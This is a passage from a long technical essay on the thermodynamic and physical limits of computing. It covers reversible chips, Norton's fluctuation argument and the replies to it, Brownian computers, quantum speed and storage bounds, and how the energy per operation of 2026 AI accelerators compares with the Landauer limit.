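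Both figures exclude refrigeration, which would multiply the energy by at least 71 in a 300 K room. Fridman and colleagues tested a vortex memory with a claimed million-fold advantage over present chips, but Amir (2026) notes in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* that cooling shrinks this advantage considerably.

### Vaire's test chip

Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021, is trying to sell reversible chips that work at room temperature. Vaire said early tests of its components showed that it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this when *Fortune* reported it in May 2025 (Kahn, 2025).

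The first complete chip, Ice River, did less well. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit it describes as an adder, at 500 megahertz. A factor of 1.41 means a saving of 29%, so the two reports agree. The numbers appear to come from Vaire, and no outside laboratory seems to have published measurements of the chip.

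Ice River is novel mainly because it combines reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on one chip. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but had "a challenge ahead". Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told Clarke that the engineers had concentrated on the power supply and left the logic simple and unoptimised (*Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). A second chip was to focus on the logic and on competing with ordinary chips in speed, power and area. In late November 2026, Vaire's website listed no results from the second chip. FirstPrinciples reports that the company is aiming for a competitive product in 2027 or 2028.

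### Reversible AI, in chips and time

There seems to be no published estimate of how much of an AI workload could run reversibly, but Bennett's theorem implies that all of it could in principle. A neural network mostly multiplies numbers by stored weights and adds up the products, and exact addition is reversible. Rounding the results, or replacing negative numbers with zero, does discard information, so the machine would have to keep each layer's output until it had copied the final answer and could run backwards. A 100-layer network would need 199 layer runs and memory for 100 layers' outputs. Bennett's 1989 scheme could reduce the memory to 19 layers' outputs but would need 361 layer runs.

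Thornton expects adiabatic circuits to handle the repetitive arithmetic in AI processors and conventional logic to handle control, so the savings would apply to only part of a processor's energy use. If the arithmetic used half of the energy and adiabatic circuits cut that to a fifth, the processor's total would fall by 40%. Even a perfect adiabatic circuit could save no more than 50% in this example.

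Slower operation also requires more chips. As Earley explained to FirstPrinciples, a reversible chip at half the speed draws a quarter of the power, so two of them do the same work as one full-speed chip for half the electricity. By this rule, a tenfold saving takes ten times as many chips. Running backwards adds steps, which increases the number further. If it doubles the number of steps, each step must use a twentieth of the energy to achieve the same saving. Each step then takes twenty times as long, so maintaining the same output takes forty times as many chips. If it quadruples the number of steps, 160 times as many chips are needed. This assumes that a reversible chip at full speed loses as much energy per step as an ordinary one, and it ignores leakage, which grows with the number of chips.

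AI suits this trade-off better than most computing because many chips can work on different parts of a calculation at once. According to Quanta Magazine, cooler chips could also sit closer together, which would save space and shorten the distance data travel. But a language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so extra chips cannot fully restore the speed of a single answer, though they can serve more users at once.

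## Whether fluctuations defeat computing with almost no dissipation

The reversible logic chips built so far lose far more than kT per step to resistance, leakage and their power supplies. Better engineering could reduce all of these losses. Norton argues that even an ideal machine would have another loss, because thermal fluctuations stop any molecular-scale step from finishing unless it produces more entropy than the k ln 2 of Landauer's principle. If so, Bennett was wrong to expect useful computing at well under kT per step, and making a program logically reversible would save little.

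### The no-go argument

Norton's argument in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013) uses free energy, F = E − TS, where E is a system's energy and S its entropy. At a fixed temperature T, a system tends to move toward lower free energy.

1. Take one step of a computation, together with the apparatus that drives it. This whole system exchanges heat with a bath at temperature T, but no work.
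2. Thermal motion carries the system back and forth between the stages of the step. The probability of finding it at a given stage is proportional to e^(−F/kT), where F is the free energy at that stage.
3. A thermodynamically reversible process is in balance at every stage, with no net force pushing it forward or back. F must therefore be the same at every stage.
4. Every stage is then equally probable. A system that has reached the end is as likely to jump back to the start as to stay, so the process never reliably finishes.

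A computation is more likely to be found at its end than at its start only if the free energy falls along the way. A fall of 3 kT makes the end about 20 times as probable as the start, and produces at least 3k of entropy. A fall of kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT, gives odds of two to one, while 25 kT gives odds of 7.2 × 10^10 to one. Cooling the machine reduces the energy needed but not the entropy, which depends only on the odds.

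For a large machine, 25 kT is negligible. It is about 10^-19 joules, and lifting a gram by a millimetre takes about 10^14 times as much. A large engine can therefore run very close to balance and still finish each stroke. In a molecular computer, however, 25 kT per step would be 36 times the Landauer bound.

In Norton's example, a single gas molecule in a cylinder holds up a weighted piston. If the piston weighs Mg, the molecule's average pressure balances it at a height of kT/Mg. But the piston also has thermal energy, which makes its height fluctuate by the same amount, kT/Mg. The piston therefore jumps about through the whole volume of the gas instead of rising gently and doing kT ln 2 of work.

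### What drives the step

Ladyman and Robertson (2014), in *Going Round in Circles*, reject the idea that computing processes advance by fluctuations alone. Forces also drive a computer. A gas passes through the same states when it is compressed as when it expands, but in the opposite order, so the probabilities of those states cannot determine which process occurs. They also object that Norton's formula should give a bell curve centred on equilibrium, not equal probabilities. This objection is weak, because the bell curve appears only where the free energy has a minimum, and in a balanced process the free energy is flat.

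Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, also appeal to driving forces. In their version of Landauer's erasure, an electric field pushes a charged particle into the chosen well, so the particle doesn't depend on a chance fluctuation to get there.

Norton answers that the system already includes the driving apparatus. His *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation* states this explicitly, giving the weighted piston as an example. In a reply to Jordan and Manikandan, he adds that the electric field and the circuitry that produces it also fluctuate. Einstein had shown that fields must fluctuate, since otherwise a particle could turn all its thermal energy into radiation and break the second law. Three of the four steps in the proposed erasure are supposed to be reversible, but Norton holds that each of the three must separately produce entropy.

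Counting the energy used by the apparatus is fair, since a working computer has to supply it. In Jun and colleagues' control run, moving a barrier took almost no work, which shows that the memory itself need not dissipate several kT per step. But their figure for the work leaves out the apparatus, and Ladyman and Robertson report that Norton objects to the same omission in the 2012 experiment.

The apparatus need not be in thermal equilibrium, however. A one-milligram piston moving at a millimetre per second has about 10^8 kT of kinetic energy, so collisions with single molecules hardly affect it. Norton replies that such a piston is far from equilibrium, so the process is not thermodynamically reversible. That is correct by his definition, but a body far from equilibrium can still produce very little entropy, as a flywheel spinning in a near-vacuum does. The no-go argument proves that perfectly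 balanced apparatus makes no net progress, but it sets no minimum dissipation for apparatus that is already moving. Ladyman and Robertson accept that fluctuations may rule out reversible processes at the molecular scale, and claim only that Norton's argument does not prove it.

### One drive for many bits

Suppose every completed step needs a free-energy fall of 25 kT. The formula applies to the free energy of the whole system, so the total fall required depends on how many separate steps have to finish, not on how many bits change. If one drive moves a million bits together, so that all of them advance or none do, a total fall of 25 kT, or 0.000025 kT per bit, gives the same odds as before.

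In an adiabatic chip, a single power-clock voltage drives hundreds of gates. The gates must all keep up with the voltage, which requires energy barriers of tens of kT, but a machine can in principle recover the energy it puts into a barrier. Each bit also loses energy to friction, and this loss shrinks as the machine slows down.

Norton (2013), in *All Shook Up*, likewise concludes that the minimum dissipation depends on the number of discrete steps a machine must complete, not on the logic of the program. An ordinary computer has many steps because each operation has to finish before the next one starts. A computer that joined all its operations into one continuous process would have only one.

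### Computing by random motion

An alternative is to keep thermal motion out. Fredkin and Toffoli designed a "ballistic" computer in which hard balls bounce off fixed mirrors and one another, and the presence or absence of a ball represents a 1 or a 0. With perfect parts it would dissipate nothing. But Bennett points out that each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their paths, so an initial error of one part in 10^15 makes the result unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even perfect balls would leave their intended paths within a few hundred collisions, because turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars slightly changes the gravity acting on the balls. Correcting the paths would dissipate energy.

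Bennett's own design, the Brownian computer, uses thermal motion to compute. One version is a frictionless clockwork whose loosely fitting parts interlock so that they can move only along the path of the computation. The program is logically reversible, so this path has no branches. Random knocks push the machine forward and backward along it. A backward move undoes the last operation and a later forward move repeats it, so moving backward is not an error.

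RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, works in much the same way. It can add a letter to the RNA or remove the last one. In bacteria, a plentiful supply of raw materials drives it forward at about 30 letters per second. It dissipates about 20 kT per letter and makes less than one mistake in 10,000. If the raw materials were only 10% above their equilibrium concentration, the enzyme would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back. It would then dissipate kT ln(11/10), or about 0.1 kT, for each letter gained. This is far below Norton's 3 kT, because no letter has to be final before the enzyme moves on to the next.

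A driving energy of ε per step makes forward moves e^(ε/kT) times as frequent as backward ones. When ε is small, the speed is proportional to it. Running too slowly also causes more copying errors, because the enzyme moves back and forth many times for each net step forward, and every move carries a small risk of error. Bennett estimates that an enzyme with an intrinsic error rate of one in 10,000 would make about one error per 1,000 letters at 0.1 kT per step, and that at 0.0001 kT its copies would be almost worthless. Larger and more selective binding sites could lower the intrinsic rate, so this limit depends on the hardware.

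With no driving energy, the machine moves forward and backward at random and needs about t² moves to complete t steps. For a million steps at one move per nanosecond, that takes about 17 minutes instead of a millisecond. The machine keeps moving after it reaches the last step, so the chance of finding it there much later is only 1/t, or one in a million in this example.

A small bias solves both problems, although, as Condon and colleagues note, the energy it uses is proportional to the number of steps. The machine still spends only about ε/kT of its time in the final state. Bennett therefore adds a larger drop in energy at the end, of

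kT ln(kT/ε) + kT ln(1/η),

which reduces the chance of not finding the answer to η. With a bias of 0.1 kT and η of 1%, the extra drop is 6.9 kT, however long the computation.

### The entropy of finishing

Norton (2013), in *Brownian Computation Is Thermodynamically Irreversible*, shows that a Brownian computer runs irreversibly, however slow it is. The machine starts in the first of n stages. Once released, it spreads over all of them, as a gas does when it expands into a vacuum, and this produces k ln n of entropy even though no heat flows. Norton therefore rejects Bennett's comparison of the machine to an ideal heat engine, whose dissipation vanishes as its speed approaches zero.

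An energy trap at the end of the computation can hold the machine there. If the trap makes the odds of finding the machine in it O to 1, it adds k ln(1 + O) to the entropy. The table applies the formulas of Norton and Bennett to a computation of a million steps. In the two lower rows, the machine has a 99% chance of being in its final state when someone looks.

| How the machine runs | Entropy produced | Moves needed |
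|---|---|---|
| Each step finishes separately, with a fall of 25 kT | 25,000,000 k | about a million |
| Bias of 0.1 kT per step and a larger drop at the end | 100,000 k | about 20 million |
| No bias and a trap at the end | 18 k | about a trillion |

Norton is right that the total entropy created never reaches zero. But by his own formula, a million logical steps can create only 18k of entropy, about as much as erasing 27 random bits releases. He describes joining steps as an "escape" from the no-go result, and its main drawback is that the computation takes longer. In *On Brownian computation*, Norton (2014) proposes a modified procedure that comes as close to reversibility as fluctuations allow.

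Reusing the machine requires returning it to the first stage. If it has spread evenly over n stages, this takes at least kT ln n of work, or about 13.8 kT for a million stages.

### A machine that needs no reset

*Harvesting Brownian Motion* (Doty, Kornerup and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for a Brownian computer that needs neither a bias nor a reset. The computer needs no input because it only draws random samples, such as the large random primes used in encryption keys.

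The machine wanders along a line of positions. A randomiser in the middle replaces the program's random bits whenever the machine crosses from one side to the other. On each side of the randomiser, a copy of the computation is followed by a long stretch of positions that all hold the finished output. Each stretch takes up a third of the line, so the machine spends a third of its time in each, and the chance of finding an answer no longer shrinks as the program gets longer.

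An observer checks a marker that shows whether the machine is in the left stretch, the right stretch or neither, and accepts a sample only from the stretch opposite the one that gave the last sample. The machine must cross the randomiser to get there, so the new sample is independent of the old one. For a program of T steps that uses r random bits, the observer waits a time proportional to T² + r² between checks, and each check succeeds at least a quarter of the time.

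The machine stays in equilibrium, so it produces no entropy, but reading and storing the samples still takes energy. Erasing a record of 100 random bits, for example, releases at least 69 kT of heat, however many steps the program had. The design therefore overcomes the objections about finishing and resetting, but only for sampling. Using a computer to answer questions also requires changing its input, which disturbs the equilibrium, and Doty and colleagues do not count the energy this would take.

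### Merging paths and parallel parts

Where two computation paths merge, a Brownian machine has one way forward and two ways back, so it tends to drift backward into states that were never part of its computation. Bennett estimated that preventing this takes a driving energy of about kT ln 2 for each bit discarded.

*Phase transitions in time complexity of Brownian circuits* (Okajima and Hukushima, 2026) reports simulations of this effect in circuits that add binary numbers. Particles wander along wires, and when two arrive at a gate together, the gate moves them to another pair of wires. In a conventional adder, the average computation time grew in proportion to the number of digits when forward moves were more than 1.43 times as frequent as backward ones, and exponentially below that ratio. By the formula for the bias, this threshold corresponds to 0.36 kT per step.

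A design that produces the sum and the carry at the same time would be faster in ordinary electronics because its path from input to output is shorter. Here it needed a ratio of 2.34, or 0.85 kT per step. Another design, which passes on the carry before working out the sum, took exponentially long at every ratio. For an idealised circuit in which two paths merge at every step, the threshold ratio is exactly 2, or kT ln 2 per step.

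Okajima and Hukushima conjecture that nearly all circuits of reasonable size need a positive bias. They found a general design that works without one, but it would need about two billion gates for 30 inputs. The conjecture cannot extend to every Brownian machine, because Bennett's reversible programs follow a single path. Doty and colleagues also prove that their unbiased machine needs neither exponential time nor an exponentially long description. The conjecture is best read as a warning about circuits with merging or parallel paths.

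Parallel parts cause delays even when nothing merges. Suppose 100 independent gates must all be finished at the same moment. If forward moves are ten times as frequent as backward ones, each gate is finished 10/11 of the time, but all 100 are finished together only 0.007% of the time. Raising the ratio to 100 takes 4.6 kT per gate and brings this to 37%. To keep this percentage from falling as gates are added, the energy per gate must grow with the logarithm of the number of gates.

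*On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) describes a similar delay when two weakly driven molecular machines have to meet to exchange data. The one that arrives first keeps drifting away. With 11 forward moves for every 10 back, each machine would be at the meeting point about 1/11 of the time, and both would be there together about 1/121 of the time. These waits could make communication between the machines impractical.

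Norton's argument therefore shows that a computation cannot finish, and stay finished, in perfect balance with its surroundings. It does not show that every logical operation must produce more than k ln 2 of entropy, because many operations can share one drive or one final trap. Fast, highly parallel computers would still have to complete and synchronise a large number of steps, and would likely dissipate at least several kT at each one. Even if every gate dissipated 25 kT, reversible computing could still improve about a thousandfold on the 33,000 kT that Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury estimated for the smallest CMOS inverter.

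## Limits on speed, memory and size

A computer that dissipated almost no energy would still face physical limits. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a machine with a given energy can change and how many bits it can hold. The speed of light limits how quickly its parts can communicate, and any heat it releases must leave through its surface.

### How fast a state can change

Two quantum states are perfectly distinguishable if some measurement can always tell them apart. Physicists call such states orthogonal. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 moves between two such states, and the time t this takes obeys two bounds:

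t ≥ h/4ΔE and t ≥ h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm derived the first bound in 1945. In it, ΔE is the spread (standard deviation) of the system's energy. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved the second, in which E is the average energy above the lowest the system can have.

A quantum state is usually a combination of components with different energies. Each component has a phase, which turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to its energy. Only differences between phases are observable, so an isolated atom with one exact energy never changes, however large that energy is. A state becomes distinguishable from an earlier one when the differences between its phases have changed enough. This takes longer when little energy is available, because the phases turn slowly.

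The fastest-changing state has two equal components with energies 0 and 2E, so its average energy is E. After a time h/4E, the phase of the 2E component has made half a turn while the phase of the other has not changed, so the new state is orthogonal to the original. After another h/4E, the system returns to its original state.

The general proof is short. If the state has probability pₙ of having energy Eₙ, its overlap with its original self after time t is

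S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h).

For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When the states are orthogonal, the real and imaginary parts of S are both zero, so t must be at least h/4E.

Both bounds are needed. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound accounts for the atom that never changes, because that atom's energy has no spread. But a small chance of an enormous energy can make the spread arbitrarily large while the average stays fixed. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the Mandelstam–Tamm time can then be arbitrarily close to zero, and only the bound on average energy still limits the speed.

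This form of the Margolus–Levitin bound assumes that the forces on the system do not change with time. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) notes that the Mandelstam–Tamm bound still holds when the forces change, if one averages the energy spread over time. For a computer with changing control signals, one can apply the Margolus–Levitin bound to the whole machine, including its controls and power supply.

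*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) reports that quantum computers run at the Margolus-Levitin limit if one counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their gates. A gate lasting 10 nanoseconds needs at least 1.7 × 10^-26 joules of this energy, about four millionths of kT at room temperature. Noise makes the limit harder to reach. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a state with some probability of being in every configuration open to the system cannot reach it exactly.

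### A kilogram of pure energy

In *Nature* in 2000, Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the bound to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy is mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules. If all of this energy drove logic gates, the machine could make

4mc²/h = 5.4 × 10^50

changes of state per second. This rate applies to gates that flip back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a long sequence of states, all distinguishable from one another, can run only half as fast. The maximum is then 2.7 × 10^50 per second for a kilogram, or 3 × 10^33 for each joule.

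Parallel processing does not raise the total. Dividing the energy among a thousand gates makes each one a thousand times slower.

An ordinary computer is much slower because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its atoms and plays no part in computing. It also uses a great many electrons for each bit. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter would perform about 10^40 operations per second if every nucleus stored a bit and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing.

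The machine holds the energy in these bounds and could in principle reuse it. In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, a theoretical study of idealised machines, Woods (2024) examines how the gate rate depends on power, defined as the machine's initial energy divided by its running time. In a simple model, a puck slides without friction along a track and triggers a gate each time it moves its own length. Doubling the puck's speed takes four times the energy, so for a fixed running time the gate rate grows only as the square root of the power. Woods proves that the same rule holds for any machine whose control system is in a classical state. Specially prepared quantum states of the control system could make the rate nearly proportional to power, even if the data were ordinary bits. A hundredfold increase in power would then speed up the machine almost a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

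### Bremermann's older limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no machine or organism could process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He rounded this up from c²/h, which is 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, a quarter of the rate Lloyd calculated for the same mass.

Bremermann argued that a machine of mass m can use at most mc² of energy to represent data. He took the uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting time t cannot resolve energies closer together than h/t. The machine could then distinguish at most mc²t/h units of energy in that time, each representing one bit.

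Bremermann's use of the uncertainty principle is doubtful because, as Lloyd points out, Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown that measuring an energy accurately does not require a minimum time. The principle instead limits how fast a state can change. Bremermann later reached a similar result by inserting quantum noise into Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. Bekenstein and Schiffer report in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* that this version was criticized for drawing a quantum conclusion from a classical formula. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also calls the validity of Bremermann's treatment largely disputed.

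His number is better justified as a limit on communication. Bekenstein and Schiffer consider a signal that lasts a time τ and consists of quanta whose energies are multiples of h/τ. They show that at most 2^(Eτ/h) different signals have a total energy of no more than E. A signal can therefore carry at most Eτ/h bits, or E/h bits per second, which is again 1.36 × 10^50 for the mass-energy of one kilogram. The derivation treats the signal as periodic, and they expect an exact treatment to give a slightly higher limit. They do not extend the result to computation because they think the relation between computation and communication is not well enough understood.

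### Many gates in one change of state

Calling 5.4 × 10^50 a limit on *operations* per second assumes that every logical operation takes the machine to a distinguishable state. This is true of ordinary computers, but *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that it need not be for a quantum computer.

Jordan's machine runs a program of G gates by moving a pointer along a line of positions, applying one gate each time the pointer moves forward one position. The pointer is a quantum wave spread over roughly G positions, so it has no definite location. Idle steps before and after the program let the whole wave start before the first gate and finish after the last.

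When such a broad wave moves forward one position, it still overlaps almost completely with where it was, so a single gate hardly changes the state of the machine. However many gates the program has, the machine passes through only about three distinguishable states over the whole run: the wave before the program, over it and beyond it. The total running time is therefore comparable to the minimum time for flipping a single bit with the same energy. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the gates act in the right order because the pointer must pass them in sequence. In one worked example, the machine finishes the program with a probability of at least 88%.

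Jordan's construction does not give unlimited speed. In the faster of his two designs, the gate rate stays constant while the spread in energy shrinks as the program gets longer. Running ever faster at a fixed energy would require the forces between the machine's parts to grow with the length of the program. Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this, and whether such a machine could tolerate noise. He expects that limits on how densely quantum bits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them would restore a maximum speed.

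*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example of one qubit solving a problem faster than the limit for ordinary hardware by passing through states that are not fully distinguishable. The figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is therefore a firm limit for a machine that leaves a readable result after every operation, but energy alone does not limit the speed of every possible quantum computer.

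### How much a kilogram can store

The number of bits a system can hold is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of distinguishable states open to it. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that for a system of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, this number is at most

2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

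Bekenstein inferred the bound from black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. When a box of matter falls into a black hole, the box's entropy disappears from the outside world, and the black hole's area grows by an amount that depends on the box's energy and size. If the box could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it in could lower the total entropy and break the second law. Bekenstein and Schiffer describe later support for the bound from counting quantum states directly, without using gravity. In 2008, Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound in quantum field theory.

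No known way of storing data in a kilogram of that size comes near the limit. Lloyd estimated what a kilogram in a litre could hold by imagining all of its mass converted to light with energy E. The light would have a temperature T of 5.9 × 10^8 K and an entropy of 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including more kinds of low-mass particles would change this very little, since ten thousand times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per nucleus would hold about 10^25 bits.

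| One kilogram as | Bits | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 |
| Light filling one litre | 2.1 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| A black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| *Bekenstein bound for a radius of 10 cm* | 2.6 × 10^42 | |

The black hole holds the least information because its radius is only 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. The Bekenstein bound is proportional to the radius, and at this size it equals the black hole's capacity, about 5 petabytes. Storing as much information in a sphere of 10-centimetre radius as a black hole of that size could hold would take about eleven times the mass of the Earth. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Nobody knows whether one could be programmed or read.

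Even a memory of 10^25 bits would be hard to use. Reading 1% of it through a single connection at 10^12 bits per second would take about 3,200 years, so the machine would need a huge number of connections working in parallel.

### Waiting for light

Light travels 16 centimetres in one tick of an Nvidia H100's 1.83-gigahertz clock, so two parts that must exchange a request and a reply within one tick can be at most 8 centimetres apart. In practice they must be closer, because signals in wires travel more slowly than light. A message takes at least 61 ticks to cross a 10-metre room. If the clock were a thousand times faster, light would travel 0.16 millimetres per tick.

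The delay matters most when each step depends on the result of the previous one. It affects parallel work less, because distant parts can keep computing while signals travel between them. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so nearly all operations would have to use nearby bits.

Light delay is rarely the main obstacle between close neighbours. Lloyd considers a gate that uses the electric force between two particles, each with the charge of an electron. The force weakens with distance, so the gate slows down as the particles move apart, and its operating time is always about 215 times the time light takes to travel between them. Light delay mainly restricts communication across a large machine, and packing the parts more closely in three dimensions reduces it.

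### Getting the heat out

Dense packing makes cooling harder, because heat production grows with volume while the heat leaves through the surface. Suppose a ball of radius R contains n devices per cubic metre, each of which switches f times a second and releases heat ε per switch. If the surface can pass at most q watts per square metre, then

(4/3)πR³ × nfε ≤ 4πR² × q,

so

f ≤ 3q/(nεR).

Doubling the radius gives the ball eight times as many devices, but each can run only half as fast. The total switching rate therefore grows only fourfold, in proportion to the surface. Once the machine reaches this limit, adding devices inside the same ball does not increase the total rate. Pumping coolant through the interior raises q, but the coolant must enter and leave through the surface.

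Take a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres and devices 100 nanometres apart, or 4.2 × 10^18 devices in all. If the surface can pass 100 watts per square centimetre, the ball can release about 126 kilowatts. At 300 K, the average device can then switch at the following rates:

| Heat per switch | Switches per second |
|---|---|
| 33,000 kT, as estimated for a very small CMOS inverter | 220 |
| 65 kT, if the machine dissipates the whole barrier of a reliable bit | 110,000 |
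| kT ln 2, the Landauer bound | 10 million |

If every device ran at 1.83 gigahertz, the ball could be no more than 0.57 millimetres in radius, even if each switch released only kT ln 2 of heat. Heat would therefore limit this dense machine to a size far smaller than the 16 centimetres that light travels in one tick.

Spreading the same devices over a single flat layer would solve the heat problem. At the Landauer bound and 1.83 gigahertz, the layer would release only 0.05 watts per square centimetre. But it would be about 200 metres on each side, and light would take roughly a thousand times as long to cross it as to cross the ball. Designers of large irreversible machines must therefore trade heat against delay.

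Reversible operation relaxes the heat limit because slower steps release less heat. If the heat per step is af, where a is a constant that depends on the hardware, the same calculation gives

f ≤ √(3q/(naR)).

Doubling the radius now slows each device by a factor of only 1.4, so the total rate grows 5.7-fold instead of fourfold. Packing more devices into the same ball also helps, since four times as many devices at half the speed perform twice as many operations per second while producing the same heat. Leakage and the extra steps of reversible programs would limit these gains.

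A reversible machine must also erase its errors. Each error adds an unknown bit, and erasing that bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. In the 10-centimetre ball running at 1.83 gigahertz, this heat alone would exceed the cooling capacity only if more than about one switch in 175 went wrong. Lloyd's laptop works so much faster that it could tolerate only about one error in 10^10 operations. Erasing even those errors would mean radiating 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun.

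### Which limits could bind before heat

The time signals take to travel, even at the speed of light, already constrains computers. A calculation with many steps that must run in sequence across a large machine could reach this limit even if the machine released no heat.

The number of atoms could limit storage before heat does, because a bit behind an energy barrier needs no power to keep its value. The Bekenstein bound for a kilogram within 10 centimetres is more than 10^17 times higher than one bit per nucleus, so it does not constrain any memory made of ordinary matter.

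Ordinary electronics run far below the quantum speed limit. At 300 K, a bit with a 40 kT barrier has enough energy for about 10^15 changes per second, hundreds of thousands of times the clock rate of a current processor. Even the Landauer minimum energy is enough for up to 17 trillion changes per second under the Margolus–Levitin bound.

This threshold is proportional to temperature. It is about 240 billion changes per second at 4.2 K and about 580 million at 0.01 K, a typical temperature for superconducting quantum computers. Under the quantum speed limit, a gate that takes less than about 1.7 nanoseconds at 0.01 K needs more energy than erasing a bit would. Very cold machines that recover most of their energy are therefore the most likely to reach the quantum speed limit before the limits set by heat.

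## AI chips and the human brain measured against the bound

At room temperature, heat limits a computer long before the quantum speed limit does, so the Landauer bound is the natural benchmark for AI hardware. Comparing a chip with the bound requires knowing how much energy it uses and how many bits it erases per FLOP. Manufacturers' specifications give a fair estimate of the energy. The number of bits depends on what one counts as an erasure, and this choice can change the result by a factor of thirty or more.

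### Energy per FLOP in late 2026

A chip's power divided by its peak speed gives its energy per FLOP. AI chips work mainly with numbers of 4, 8 or 16 bits, and operations on shorter numbers take less energy. Makers sometimes quote "sparse" speeds, which apply only when the chip can skip some of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. The figures here use the lower "dense" speeds.

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for its Vera Rubin platform rates the Rubin graphics processor (GPU) at 35 × 10^15 FLOPs per second with 4-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. The datasheet mentions the chip's power only in the notes to its performance comparisons, which assume 1,800 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the final rating at 2,300 watts. AMD lists slightly higher speeds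 for its MI455X, launched in July 2026, but doesn't list its power. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) suggests more than 2,000 watts. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a smaller chip that delivers over 10 × 10^15 4-bit FLOPs per second within 750 watts.

The table gives the energy per FLOP in femtojoules (10^-15 joules). The 2022 H100 is there for comparison.

| Chip and assumed power | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
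|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 51 | 103 | 450 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 66 | 131 | 575 |
| MI455X at 2,000 W (probably too low) | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| Maia 200 at 750 W | 75 | 150 | – |
| H100 at 700 W | – | 350 | 700 |

Real workloads use more energy per FLOP than the table shows. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that GPU clusters achieve only 45–55% of their theoretical speed. A chip that drew full power at half its peak speed would use twice the energy in the table for each useful FLOP. The rest of the data centre also needs power. GPUs account for only about 40% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

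NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site is more favourable. It lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined 7 × 10^20 8-bit FLOPs per second, which works out to 143 femtojoules per FLOP. But this allows only 2,500 watts per GPU for everything on the site, including networking and ordinary processors. If each GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 8 megawatts would be left for the rest. The GPUs probably run below full power, so they may not all reach their peak speed at once.

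Scientific computing, which needs 64-bit numbers, uses far more energy per operation. The most efficient supercomputer in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) performed 73 billion FLOPs per joule on a standard benchmark. That is 13.6 picojoules (10^-12 joules) per FLOP, about a hundred times the Rubin's 8-bit figure.

### From FLOPs to erasures

The simplest way to convert FLOPs into erased bits is to subtract the bits that come out from the bits that go in. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a 2025 research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reasoned that an 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits, which they rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. At 300 K, erasing 10 random bits releases at least 2.87 × 10^-20 joules, so the limit is about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs per joule. They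 assumed that then-current chips managed about 10^13 FLOPs per joule and put the gap at roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude. For the Rubin at 2,300 watts, the gap is a factor of 4.6 million, or 6.7 orders of magnitude.

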